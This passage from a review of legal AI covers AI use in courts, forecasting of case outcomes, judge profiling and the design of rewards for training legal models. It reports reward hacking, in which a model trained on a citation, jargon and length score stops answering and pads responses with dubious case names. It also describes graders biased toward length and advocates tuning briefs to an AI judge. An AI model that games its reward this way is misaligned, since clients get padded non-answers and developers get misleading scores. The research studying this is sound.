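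But the 51% is not the probability that a court finds an omitted case. Suppose the briefs in a group of appeals leave out 100 important decisions, and the courts find 20 of them. The study would count those 20 as cases that the courts found independently, but it would have no record of the other 80. Many of the cases the courts added may also have been unimportant. Dozens of decisions state the same rule about how closely an appeals court reviews a trial judge's findings, and it rarely matters if the brief cites one and the court another.

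The figures come from appeals that ended in a signed opinion, so they may not apply to a trial judge with a full day of eviction hearings. In the bakery example, the program gains by leaving out the adverse decision whenever the judge has less than an even chance of finding it. The same program might therefore disclose the decision to an appeals court but omit it in a crowded housing court, where the judge may be much less likely to find it.

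Bennardo and Chew also found that, of the cases cited in opinions with a clear winner, 41% had appeared in the winner's briefs and 32% in the loser's. A judge who has already decided for one side will naturally use that side's cases to explain why, so this difference doesn't show that the winners' citations persuaded the court.

Better software could make omissions easier to catch. Tippett and colleagues suggest a free tool that compares a brief with others on the same subject and shows judges and their clerks which commonly cited cases are missing. In the tenant's case, the tool would probably flag the decision if other landlords' lawyers often cite it. It would be less useful for a recent decision that few briefs have cited yet. Building the tool would require open access to briefs and rulings, which federal courts charge for and state courts make available very unevenly.

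A court's own research also protects it only if that research is independent of the lawyers' research. Bennardo and Chew suggest, as one possible reason for the low overlap, that lawyers and judges use different databases, which can return very different cases for the same search. That is inefficient, but it gives a court a chance to find what a lawyer missed. If the two sides and the judge's clerk all come to rely on the same AI research tool, they may all miss a decision that it ranks too low.

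### When software reads the briefs

Courts in several countries already use AI in their own work. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) reports that Brazilian courts are building their own generative AI systems for core judicial tasks, under national rules that ban some uses and put safeguards on others. Chinese courts use software that finds similar cases and drafts judgments. American courts have been more cautious, running local pilots and experiments instead of a national system. In private arbitration, the American Arbitration Association announced in September 2025 that it would offer an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone, with a human arbitrator reviewing its work.

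It is unclear how many judges and arbitrators were using AI to read briefs by late 2026. A judge can paste two briefs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for a summary, and the parties may never find out. Even a summary can affect the outcome if it gives one side's main point a paragraph and the other side's a clause.

If the software only summarizes and compares the briefs, it will not catch the decision missing from the tenant's brief. It may even make the omission harder to notice, because the judge gets a tidy summary that seems to cover the whole dispute. If the software searches the law itself, it could find the decision in seconds. The way courts use AI could therefore determine whether lawyers gain anything by leaving decisions out.

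An AI reader is also easier to study than a human one. Commercial profiles of individual judges rely on past rulings, and a judge may have issued only a few dozen on a given subject. If an advocate knows or can guess which model the court uses, a drafting tool can test thousands of versions of a brief on that model overnight. The advocates in Suttle and Lillis's experiment wrote their arguments without knowing which model would judge them and got no feedback, so a tool that tuned its briefs to a particular AI judge would probably gain a larger advantage than they did.

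Reading the briefs may not reveal this kind of tuning. The two law graduates thought GPT-4o's arguments were about as good as most of the others, yet some model judges rejected them nine times out of ten when GPT-5.1 argued the other side. A clerk could find two briefs equally good without knowing that the court's software would almost always favor one of them. Running the software again with the briefs in reverse order would expose some unreliable results, but not a bias toward one brief that holds in either order.

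## How well can case outcomes be predicted, and what follows from acting on the predictions?

A tool that keeps the draft with the higher predicted chance of winning is only as good as the prediction. The same is true of more ordinary decisions, such as whether a lawyer takes a client or how much a defendant offers to settle. In ordinary lawsuits, software does clearly better than always guessing the most common outcome, and it is nearly always right about a small group of easy cases. But an accurate forecast can still be a poor guide to who deserves to win, and people who act on forecasts can change the outcomes that later forecasts are based on.

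### Forecasting the Supreme Court

Early research concentrated on top courts, whose decisions are public and well documented. Ruger, Kim and colleagues (2004), in *The supreme court forecasting project*, tested a statistical model against legal experts on the United States Supreme Court's 2002 term. Both predicted before oral argument whether the Court would affirm or reverse the lower court. The model was right in 75% of cases, while 59.1% of the experts' predictions were right.

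The 83 experts, 38 of whom had clerked for a Supreme Court justice, could read the briefs and anything else they liked, while the model used only six simple facts about each case, such as the subject area, the type of party on each side, and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. The model had learned from 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004), by the same team, calls it "essentially nonlegal." Its advantage came largely from better predicting the votes of the moderate justices, which often decided the case. The experts did better on technical disputes about procedure.

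The model could not distinguish between two affirmative action cases from 2003, one about admissions to the University of Michigan's law school and the other about its undergraduate admissions. The cases matched on all six facts, so the model predicted that Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would vote to reverse in both. But she voted to uphold the law school's program, which considered applicants individually, and against the undergraduate program, which gave minority applicants automatic points.

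Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, built a model that correctly predicted 70.2% of outcomes in 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015, using only information available before each decision. The Court affirmed in about 60% of those cases, so always predicting that it would affirm would have been right about 60% of the time. Over the last century, the model beat a simple baseline by nearly 5%.

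Newer models score higher. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) reports that a model trained on fifteen years of Supreme Court text was 82% accurate on the term that began in October 2024. Some of that improvement may have come from the Court becoming easier to predict. Josh Blackman, one of Katz's coauthors, writes in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the newer justices have left fewer votes in doubt. Another evaluation, summarized in beSpacific's *Predicting the Court*, found that language models' accuracy in predicting individual justices' votes mostly reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than legal analysis of the case.

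### When the answer is in the text

Many later studies predicted outcomes from the text of cases. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) used 584 judgments, half of which found a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Software that looked for words and phrases associated with each outcome was right 79% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

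The text came from the court's judgments, with the final ruling removed. The court writes its account of the facts after hearing the case and may choose details that support its conclusion. For example, it might describe an overcrowded cell at length when ruling for a prisoner, but in only one sentence when ruling against him. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged this problem and said they had no access to the parties' filings.

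The legal researchers Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan write in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) that many of these papers used the text of the final judgment to make their predictions. Such software can help sort old cases, but when a lawyer is deciding whether to sue, the judgment it needs hasn't been written yet.

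Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, 2026) tried to measure how much models that predict legal judgments depend on phrases that give away the outcome. They used summaries of 33,158 claims decided by the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Their main model scored 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while two PhD students specializing in employment law scored about 0.51 from the same summaries.

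The researchers then asked a language model which of the predictor's 5,000 three-word phrases seemed to reveal the outcome. It flagged 200, including "claimant failed to." A predictor given only those 200 phrases still scored 0.56 and beat the students. But a predictor trained without them scored 0.616, almost as high as the original 0.623.

Watson and colleagues may be too optimistic in concluding that researchers can keep using judgments if they check them for leaks. The flagged phrases are an unreliable measure of leakage, since the language model's labels matched a law professor's for only 53% of a small sample. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from," is part of the usual name for a claim about unpaid wages, which a lawyer would know from the start. Deleting phrases also does not undo the tribunal's choice of which facts to mention.

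### Forecasting lawsuits as they unfold

A fairer test uses only what the parties could have known at the time. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, using 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in federal and state courts across 12 American states. The cases ranged from injuries and contracts to bankruptcy and intellectual property, and included 835,190 filings and court orders. After each document, a model estimated the probabilities that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle.

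The researchers removed the document that recorded the outcome and everything else filed on or after its date. The model could compare a case only with similar cases that had ended before that case began. They trained the model on the oldest 80% of cases and tested it on the newest 20%.

The model predicted the right outcome for 61% of the test documents. Always predicting a settlement, the most common outcome in the test set, would have been right for 45%. The model's very confident forecasts were more accurate. Plaintiffs won 97% of the time when it put their chance of winning above 90%, and lost 95% of the time when it put their chance of losing above 90%. But these forecasts covered only about one document in twenty. When the model gave the plaintiff a middling chance of winning, its forecasts were right only about half the time.

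These figures count documents, so a long case counts for more than a short one. Because long cases are also harder to predict, the model may have been right about a larger share of cases than of documents. Accuracy fell to 54% when the researchers trained the model on some states and tested it on others.

### Which information helps

The five most useful inputs all measured how often plaintiffs had won the earlier cases most similar to the current one. The software turned each case's documents into a list of numbers so that similar texts had similar numbers, then looked up the 10, 50 or 1,000 finished cases with the closest numbers. Lera and colleagues compare this to a litigator who judges a new case by remembering old ones. The next most useful inputs were the types of parties, the choice of federal or state court, and the amount of money claimed. The records of the judge and the law firms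 contributed comparatively little.

A simpler model that had only basic facts, such as the area of law and the status of motions, was already right for 58% of documents. Adding the text, the similar cases, and the records of judges and law firms raised this to 61%. The improvement came almost entirely from cases that were fairly clear to begin with. To sort the cases, the researchers measured the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy,

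*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + *p*₃ log *p*₃),

where the *p*'s are the probabilities of the three outcomes. *H* is 0 when the model is certain of one outcome and about 1.10 when it gives each outcome a third. Among the most certain forecasts, the two models disagreed about only 3% of documents, and the fuller model was right in 90% of those disagreements. Among the least certain, they disagreed about 45% of documents, and the extra information gave no advantage.

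One likely reason that data on judges and lawyers add so little is that other inputs already reflect their influence. A good lawyer writes a more specific complaint, for example, and the complaint is one of the model's inputs. In the hardest cases, the outcome may also depend on something that no input contains. In the bakery's suit over its broken oven, the inputs would not include the email telling a manager to skip the service, or show how the owner would hold up under questioning or how a court would rule on a legal theory new to the state's courts. Lera and colleagues say their data cannot show whether hard cases are hard because the law is unsettled or because important facts are missing from the record.

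More paperwork did not make forecasts more certain on average either. Among cases of the same length, they were about as uncertain late in the case as at the start. A litigant who pays for a year of motions hoping to learn how the case will end may learn a lot privately, but the public record will probably not make a forecast much more certain.

### Why the cases that reach trial are unusual

Trial records leave out the disputes that people settled. The standard account of which disputes go to trial is George Priest and Benjamin Klein's 1984 model, which starts from each side's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning. Suppose the bakery is suing for $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $15,000. If the bakery thinks it has a 70% chance, it expects $70,000 minus $15,000 from a trial, so it should accept any offer above $55,000. If the manufacturer puts the bakery's chance at 50%,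 it expects to lose $50,000 plus $15,000, so it should pay up to $65,000. They can settle for $60,000.

If the bakery thinks its chance is 80% and the manufacturer thinks it is 40%, the bakery wants at least $65,000 and the manufacturer will pay at most $55,000, so they go to trial. In general, if settling costs nothing, the sides go to trial when

(*p*ₚ − *p*ᵈ) × *J* > *C*ₚ + *C*ᵈ,

where *p*ₚ and *p*ᵈ are the plaintiff's and defendant's estimates, *J* is the amount at stake, and *C*ₚ and *C*ᵈ are their trial costs. Here the estimates have to differ by more than 30 points. That is unlikely in a one-sided case, because both sides can see who will win, and more likely in a close one. Trials are therefore a biased sample that contains too many close cases.

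This makes win rates easy to misread. Suppose a legislature makes it much easier for businesses to sue over faulty equipment. Manufacturers will settle the claims that are now strong, so most trials will again be close cases. Plaintiffs may win about as often as before, and a developer who looked only at trials could conclude that the new law had no effect. The simplest version of the theory predicts that plaintiffs win about half of all trials. According to Lera and colleagues, later studies support the idea that the disputes that reach trial are a selected group, but not that there is a uniform 50% win rate.

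The European human rights data have a related problem. In 2015, the European Court of Human Rights rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and issued 891 judgments on the merits. A model trained only on cases that reached judgment cannot estimate how likely the court is to reject a new application before that stage.

Lera and colleagues' data fit part of Priest and Klein's account. More than half of the documents with low to intermediate uncertainty came from cases that settled, compared with about a third of the most uncertain ones. But settlement was least common among the clearest cases, at about a quarter, although these should be the easiest to settle. Part of this pattern comes from the entropy measure, because settlement is one of the three outcomes it covers. Lera and colleagues also suggest that in many clear cases, one side never seriously contests the case.

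### A correct forecast can be wrong about the merits

Suppose a company that buys old debts sues a man for $3,000 that he has already repaid. He doesn't understand the court papers and never responds, so the court enters judgment against him without examining the debt. A program that had given the company a 95% chance of winning would have predicted the outcome correctly. Its prediction would have relied on the pattern that companies like this usually win against people like him, not on any evidence about whether he owed the money.

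Many of the most confident forecasts may come from routine claims, which state courts handle in large numbers and which companies often bring against people without lawyers. Lera and colleagues' model also uses a language model's rating of how professional each document looks. That is reasonable for forecasting, since a badly organized filing may well lose, but a tenant with a strong defense and no lawyer could get a low forecast because of poor formatting.

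Past injustice can affect the forecast in the same way. If a housing court has spent twenty years disbelieving tenants who say a landlord evicted them for complaining about repairs, most of the similar earlier cases will be losses for the tenant. The forecast will give the next tenant a low chance of winning even if her emails prove the landlord's motive, and it may be accurate if the court ignores those emails.

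Some outcomes in the records are also wrong. Many settlements are private, and the court's file shows only that the plaintiff dropped the case. Lera and colleagues had to count these as losses. Recorded settlements made up 34% of their cases, while an earlier study estimated the actual settlement rate in two federal districts at about two-thirds. A worker who accepted a confidential payment of $80,000 could therefore appear in the data as having lost. A tool trained on such records would underestimate the strength of claims like hers.

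Forecasts are still useful to a client. The tenant needs to know that the court is likely to rule against her, even if the ruling would be unfair, before she decides whether to spend her savings on the case. But her lawyer should also tell her what the law entitles her to.

### What forecasts can fix

Lawyers are not very good at forecasting their own cases. For *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers with a case set for trial to name the minimum result they hoped to achieve and their chance of achieving it, then compared the answers with how the cases ended. Lawyers who were 86% to 100% confident met their goals only 70% of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Experienced lawyers were no better at judging their chances than new ones. Asking some lawyers to list reasons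 they might fail did not make their estimates more accurate.

It would be unfair to the lawyers to compare that 70% with the 95% to 97% that Lera and colleagues' model achieved when it was most confident. The lawyers' cases were heading for trial, so the easy ones had probably dropped out. The lawyers had also chosen their own minimum goals, and a lawyer can win a case and still recover less than the minimum. The model was very confident about only one document in twenty, and many of those cases may hardly have been contested. A fair test would have lawyers and software forecast the same cases at the same stage.

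Even so, better forecasts could prevent a lot of waste. Suppose the bakery's real chance of winning is 45%, but the bakery puts it at 80% and the manufacturer at 40%. They will go to trial and spend $30,000 between them. If both trusted a forecast of 45%, the bakery would accept anything above $30,000 and the manufacturer would pay up to $60,000. They could settle for an amount in between and save the cost of a trial.

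Forecasts can also discourage suits that should never start. A man with a 10% chance of winning $50,000 would recover $5,000 on average, but might spend $20,000 on the case. An overconfident lawyer paid by the hour might never tell him this. An accurate forecast would save him the money and spare the person he planned to sue a lawsuit.

The software is least helpful where people most need it. The man with the hopeless case could have learned as much from a candid lawyer. The bakery's suit is difficult, and extra information did little to improve the model's forecasts in such cases. If a tool reports 45% without showing how uncertain that figure is, the two sides may base their settlement on a number that means very little.

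### When acting on a forecast makes it come true

Many lawyers who represent individuals take a share of what the client recovers and get nothing if the client loses. A lawyer who would earn $20,000 from a win and has to put in $8,000 worth of work needs at least a 40% chance of winning to break even. Lawyers have always made this calculation, but they reach different answers, so a client whom one lawyer turns away may find a more optimistic one. If every firm in town uses the same software, they will all turn away the same people. Overconfident lawyers cost some clients money, but they also take cases that a well-informed lawyer would refuse, and some of the clients in those cases deserve to win.

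The refusals can make later forecasts worse. Suppose 100 hotel cleaners a year sue for unpaid overtime. Those with lawyers win 50% of the time, while those without win 20%, because many miss deadlines or don't know how to get the hotel's time records. In the first year, half have lawyers, so 35 cleaners win, 25 with lawyers and 10 without. Local lawyers know from their own cases that they win about half of these suits.

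A company then sells the lawyers a tool, trained on all 100 cases, that estimates a cleaner's chance of winning at 35%. Suppose two fewer cleaners find a lawyer for each percentage point the estimate falls. The estimate has dropped from 50% to 35%, so 30 fewer find one. The company updates the tool each year with the latest results.

| Year | Chance of winning, as lawyers see it | Cleaners with lawyers | Cleaners who win |
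|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% (their own experience) | 50 | 35 |
| 2 | 35% (the tool) | 20 | 26 |
| 3 | 26% (the tool) | 2 | 21 |
| 4 | 21% (the tool) | 0 | 20 |

*An invented example. The number of wins in the third year is rounded.*

By the fourth year, 20 cleaners win instead of 35, although neither the law nor the hotels' conduct has changed. Meanwhile, the tool looks more accurate every year. If it predicted that every cleaner would lose, it would be right 65% of the time in the first year and 80% in the fourth. An accuracy test would not show that the tool had helped cause the losses it predicted.

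A careful developer could avoid this by forecasting separately for cleaners with and without lawyers. The forecast for a cleaner with a lawyer would then be 50%, and the lawyers would have no reason to leave. But the developer has to do this early, because by the third year only two of the cases involve a lawyer. Real lawyers would also respond less mechanically, and some firms and legal aid offices would keep taking these cases whatever the forecast. If those offices took some clients regardless of their forecasts, the results would help show whether the low forecasts were right.

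Settlements can confirm a forecast too. If each claim is worth $20,000, a hotel might offer $7,000 when the forecast gives the cleaners a 35% chance of winning, and $5,200 a year later, when the forecast is 26%. Most cleaners would probably take the money if they couldn't find a lawyer. Each payment would look like evidence that the claims were worth no more than the hotel paid. If the settlements were private and the records counted them as losses for the cleaners, the next forecast would be lower still.

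Turning away cases that are predicted to lose can also keep the law from changing, because courts mainly change the law in cases that someone brings. Clarence Gideon asked the Supreme Court to rule that Florida should have given him a lawyer, which meant overruling its 1942 decision in *Betts v. Brady*. A forecast based on earlier cases would probably have rated his chances as poor, but the Court ruled for him unanimously in 1963. Gideon had written to the Court himself from prison, so a law firm relying on such a forecast could not have stopped him, but most people who want to change the law need a lawyer to take the case.

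In April 2026, Justice Sonia Sotomayor said that AI forecasts of the Supreme Court's rulings show that "we're way too predictable." According to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*, she worried that the justices may not be open enough to new ideas. If lawyers stop bringing cases that the software predicts they will lose, the justices will hear fewer new ideas. Using predicted wins to train AI advocates could make this worse by steering them away from untested arguments.

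### Who has the better forecast

David Freeman Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach argued in 2021 that legal technology changes how information and costs are distributed between the two sides of a lawsuit. A forecast can help the sides settle by bringing their estimates of the outcome closer together if both have it, but if only one side has it, that side can use it to bargain.

An insurer disputing a homeowner's storm damage claim has records of thousands of earlier claims, including what it paid in confidential settlements. The homeowner's tool has only public records, in which many of those settlements look like losses for the policyholder. Suppose the insurer knows from its files that it usually pays about $30,000 on claims like this one, while the homeowner's tool estimates the claim is worth $12,000. An offer of $15,000 will look generous to the homeowner. Giving both sides the same software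 would not fix this unless they also had the same data.

Lera and colleagues raise a similar concern about routine cases. Software is likely to be most accurate in these cases, and the party that can afford it is often a company that files the same kind of suit thousands of times. A debt buyer could use forecasts to sue mainly people who are unlikely to respond, which would probably raise its win rate without making its claims more valid.

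### Profiling judges

Some commercial tools, such as Pre/Dicta, forecast what a particular judge will do, and others report how often a judge has granted certain motions. Their main use is tactical. For example, a plaintiff who can file in either of two courts may choose the one with friendlier judges. In some federal court divisions, a single judge hears nearly every case.

Lera and colleagues' results suggest that the judge's record adds little to a forecast of how a whole lawsuit will end. But their measure of that record was crude, since it included only how often plaintiffs had won similar cases before the judge. The judge may also matter more to a single ruling than to a lawsuit that will probably settle.

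The judge seems to matter much more where the law leaves a lot of discretion. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) studied 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists factors for the judge to consider but doesn't say how to weigh them. Models trained on one judge's rulings consistently predicted that judge's decisions better than a general model trained on 20 to 100 times as many cases. The best single-judge model scored 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the general model. The single-judge models did not work well on other judges.

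Some of that advantage may come from judges who almost always ruled for mothers, since their decisions would be easy to predict. The children in these rulings went to live with their mothers 67% of the time. A judge's tendency to rule for mothers would still matter to a father whose case came before that judge.

Zambrano replaced the judges' names with pseudonyms to comply with French privacy law. In March 2019, France made it a crime to reuse the identities of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional conduct, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiling could pressure judges or encourage litigants to shop for a favorable court, and that either could distort how the justice system works.

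Profiles of judges can also mislead. If a judge has ruled for tenants in 18 of 30 cases, the rate is 60%, but with so few cases the judge's underlying tendency could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 78%. A newspaper could easily call that judge biased because several tenants happened to have strong claims. Judges who know the public is watching their numbers might also start ruling to improve them.

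But the ban also protects judges from legitimate criticism. If similar families get different results from different judges, the public has a strong interest in knowing it, and parents can't learn from a pseudonymous study which judges differ from the rest. Even under the ban, a Paris firm that has appeared before a judge fifty times knows that judge's habits and can use that knowledge for its clients, while a father representing himself has no such experience. A better rule might let researchers publish properly tested findings about judges but limit how profiles can be used to choose a court.

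In *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviourism* (2018), Frank Pasquale and Glyn Cashwell object to the forecasts themselves. They argue that prediction models treat a judge as a black box that turns inputs into rulings, and leave no room for persuasion. A lawyer who tells a judge that a precedent is unjust offers a reason the judge can accept or reject, but a model trained on word patterns reflects only that briefs with similar words have tended to lose. They fear that wide use of models that don't account for the meaning of facts and precedents could endanger the rule of law.

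Their criticism fits the early models well. Aletras and colleagues built software that counted phrases, and suggested that a court might eventually use such a system to prioritize cases where a violation seemed very likely. An applicant with a valid but unusual complaint, or one who described it in unusual words, could then wait years longer than someone whose case resembled earlier successes. The criticism is weaker against current language models, which can follow an argument and explain why a precedent might not apply. But if their accuracy in predicting Supreme Court decisions still comes mostly from the justices' usual alignments, a lawyer with a new argument has little reason to trust their forecast of how the justices will receive it.

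## What do legal models learn when they are trained to score well?

To improve a legal model through reinforcement learning, a developer has to score the quality of its work numerically. Counting citations is the cheapest method, having another model grade the work costs more, and paying lawyers to grade it costs the most. Any of these methods can reward work that is useless to the client.

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

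In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately chose a bad measure to see what would happen. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 476 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. The questions covered subjects such as hearsay, consumer contracts and the ethics rules for New York judges. They instructed the model to end every response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No."

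The reward ignored whether the answer was right. It depended only on how many citations, legal terms and words a response contained:

reward = 1.0 × *c* + 0.7 × *j* + 0.3 × *w*

Here *c*, *j* and *w* are the numbers of standard deviations by which the response's citations, legal jargon and word count were above or below the untrained model's averages, capped at 3 in either direction. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and training made the responses that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

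| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses that gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, among responses that gave one | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Jargon terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

*Results from Sahoo and Shenk on 320 questions that the model had not seen in training.*

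The average reward rose steadily during training, while accuracy fell on all 16 tasks and reached zero on nine of them. Almost all of the drop came from missing answers. The model may have kept whatever legal ability it had, but the evidence is weak. The 65.7% figure is based on only about 35 answers, too few to rule out guessing. On a smaller set of 84 questions, the trained model gave only five answers, one of them correct.

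One question was about a clause in a consumer contract, and the correct answer was yes. The untrained model wrote only "Answer: Yes". The trained model wrote 203 words, beginning with a confident explanation of what happens to a contract when one provision is invalid. It never answered the question, so its reply would have been less useful to a customer who wanted to know their legal position.

The extra citations were also of doubtful value. In the trained model's responses to the 84 questions, the researchers' software found 12 case names, five of which were *Boxx v. Long*. Another was *Bowers v. Hardy*, which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Some of the 12 may be genuine, because the software shortened longer names, and Sahoo and Shenk say someone would have to check each one against a case database. All 12 passed an automatic test of whether they looked like case names, so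 adding that test to the reward would not have discouraged invented ones.

Sahoo and Shenk also designed a score to detect when a model only sounded like a lawyer. It used the same three features as the reward and depended mostly on length. As the responses grew longer, the score rose almost to its maximum for nearly all of them, so it no longer helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Why never answering can pay

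Sahoo and Shenk prove that, under rewards of this kind, a model that never answers the question scores at least as well as any model whose text has the same features, because the answer itself earns nothing. It scores better than a model that sometimes gives short, direct answers, because those contain fewer words, citations and legal terms. The proof assumes that a model can write equally long, jargon-filled text with or without an answer.

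The proposition shows that the reward gives a model no reason to answer, but it doesn't explain why this model stopped answering. A long essay that ended with "Answer: Yes" would have scored about the same as one that didn't. A likely reason is that the researchers limited each response to 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The reward for length kept rising until about 308 words, which is more than the limit allowed. Responses grew from an average of 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, so many probably ran out of room before the last line, where the answer belonged. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or was cut off. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show which.

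A developer could add a bonus for correct answers to the reward, but a small bonus would not be enough for short answers to outscore evasive essays. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 because it has no citations, no jargon and only two words, while the average response in the second half of training scored about 1.0. The bonus would therefore have to exceed about 2.1 for a bare correct answer to beat a typical essay that gives no answer. With a bonus of 1, the short correct answer, which serves the client best, would score about −0.1, still more than a point below the essay.

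This assumes that the model knows the right answer. Before training, it was right 55.6% of the time when it answered. If a right answer adds *b* to the score, a wrong one subtracts *b*, and no answer leaves it unchanged, answering adds an average of only 0.556*b* − 0.444*b*, or about 0.11*b*. The bonus would have to be about 19 before short answers outscored evasive essays on average. But if an essay has room for an answer at the end, any bonus makes adding one worthwhile for a model that is right more than half the time. A modest bonus would therefore probably produce long essays with answers at the end.

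Penalizing every missing answer would cause a different problem, because sometimes a lawyer should say that the available material doesn't settle the question. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, built a test of this from the criminal law of the Australian state of Victoria. Each question comes with ten passages, and when they don't contain the necessary information, the better response is to say so. A model that lost points whenever it declined to answer would learn to guess, for example about what a tenant's lease allows when it hasn't seen the lease.

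### How well can a model grade legal work?

Developers who want a better measure than word counts often use a reward model, which scores responses, and then train their model to raise that score. Franzone and colleagues tested whether reward models could pick the better of two responses. Two small general-purpose models chose correctly only 59.3% and 61.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

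Length was also part of the problem. A proper refusal is often shorter than an unsupported answer, while a complete answer may be longer than an incomplete one, so a grader that is sensitive to length can be right or wrong for reasons unrelated to law. The weaker of the two models reached 84.9% after training that included pairs rewritten to have similar lengths. Before that training, it was also biased toward "Yes" on yes-or-no questions about American housing statutes. It was right on all the questions where the answer was yes, but on only 0.3% of those where the answer was no.

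Larger models are better graders. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 1,331 pairs of responses to Chinese legal tasks. (Franzone and colleagues gave their own test the same name.) Another model or a fixed rule first scored the responses, and the researchers kept only the pairs where law students agreed about which response was better. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the better response most often, 86.9% of the time.

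The graders were generally least accurate on pairs that tested document understanding and legal writing, the two skills that matter most for judging a brief. The understanding tasks included extracting a timeline from a case file, and the writing tasks included drafting indictments and defense pleadings. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 91.8% of the legal knowledge pairs, but on 81.4% of the understanding pairs and 82.7% of the writing pairs. LegalOne-8B, a model built for legal work, was right on only 54.8% of the writing pairs.

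Showing the graders a reference answer helped a lot on most tasks and raised Claude Opus 4.7's overall accuracy to 91.8%. It helped less reliably on writing, where two of the five models tested did worse when given one. A developer can supply a reference answer for an exam question, but the bakery's lawsuit has no single correct brief.

Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. When Huang and colleagues had people independently recheck 5% of the pairs, they agreed with each other about 79% of the time, or 84% excluding ties. The kind of mistakes a grader makes also matters. Suppose it misranks 17 of every 100 pairs of briefs. Unrelated mistakes would mostly slow training down, but if most of them favored the longer brief, training would teach the model to pad. The benchmark can't easily reveal that fault because its better responses were also about a third longer on average,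 so a grader that favored longer responses would have gained some undeserved points.

Huang and colleagues also used ten graders to choose among four responses from a small model. Without selection, the model averaged 51.0 on two Chinese legal benchmarks. Selection by the best grader raised this to 54.3, while selection by the worst left it at 50.9. The test used only 50 questions from each benchmark, so small differences mean little, but graders that did well on the pairs also tended to choose better responses. Choosing among four responses is a much weaker test of a grader than reinforcement learning, which tries many thousands.

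### Rewarding the result or the reasoning

Grading a response is easier when it can be checked against what a court decided. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, used software to turn 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments into trees of legal issues. In one case, a family claims on an insurance policy after a death. The insurer must pay if the death was an accident under the policy, meaning it was sudden, fortuitous and external. Whether it was external depends on whether the person choked or died from an existing medical condition.

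A model reads the facts and the claim, then predicts the court's order and explains its reasoning. It can earn 10 points: 5 for the right order, 2 for covering the issues in the judgment, and 3 for reaching the court's conclusions on them. Two groups of Korean lawyers who graded the same 44 responses agreed closely, so the rubrics seem clear enough for people to apply consistently.

The researchers then trained two versions of a small model, Gemma-3-4B. They rewarded one only for predicting the right order and the other on the full score, which included points for reasoning. The untrained model averaged 4.02 points on the test cases. Rewarding only the order raised the average to 4.31, and rewarding the reasoning as well raised it to 4.77, close to the 4.82 of a model in the same family with almost seven times as many parameters.

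Training on the full score produced a higher full score, as expected, but it also produced more correct predictions of the order than training on the order alone. This is likely because a model can reach the right order through bad reasoning, and a reward based only on the order reinforces that reasoning. Lee and colleagues trained each version only once, so another run could change the size of the difference or reverse it.

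After training on the full score, the model covered fewer of the issues in each case. The rubric never deducts points for raising an issue, but doing so can still lower the model's expected score. Suppose a case has five issues below the final order, and the order is worth 5 points. Mentioning an issue earns 0.4 points, and reaching the right conclusion on it earns another 0.6. If the model raises the cause of death and gets it wrong, it still earns 0.4. But if that mistake makes it more than 8 percentage points more likely to get the order wrong, it loses more than 0.4 points on average, so it scores better by leaving the issue out. Lee and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, that the model learned to keep to straightforward issues because mistakes on difficult ones spread to the conclusions above them.

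A client needs to hear about difficult issues because the other side will probably raise them. A tool trained this way might give the bakery a sound analysis of the faulty oven part without discussing whether the contract's limit on claims applies. The bakery could then turn down a good settlement and learn about the limit only when the manufacturer files its response.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALEVOLVER*, go further and reward individual steps of legal research. Their model searches Chinese legal sources and predicts the law, charge and prison term in criminal cases. If a man borrows someone's phone and runs off with it, for example, a search for the elements of fraud misses the main question of whether the owner meant to give up the phone or only to lend it. Another model scores each search by criteria such as whether it includes the decisive facts, so a good search can earn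 a reward even when the final prediction is wrong. The reward also includes the accuracy of the prediction, which helps to keep the model from learning to write searches that look good but don't help it predict the outcome.

### Training on human approval

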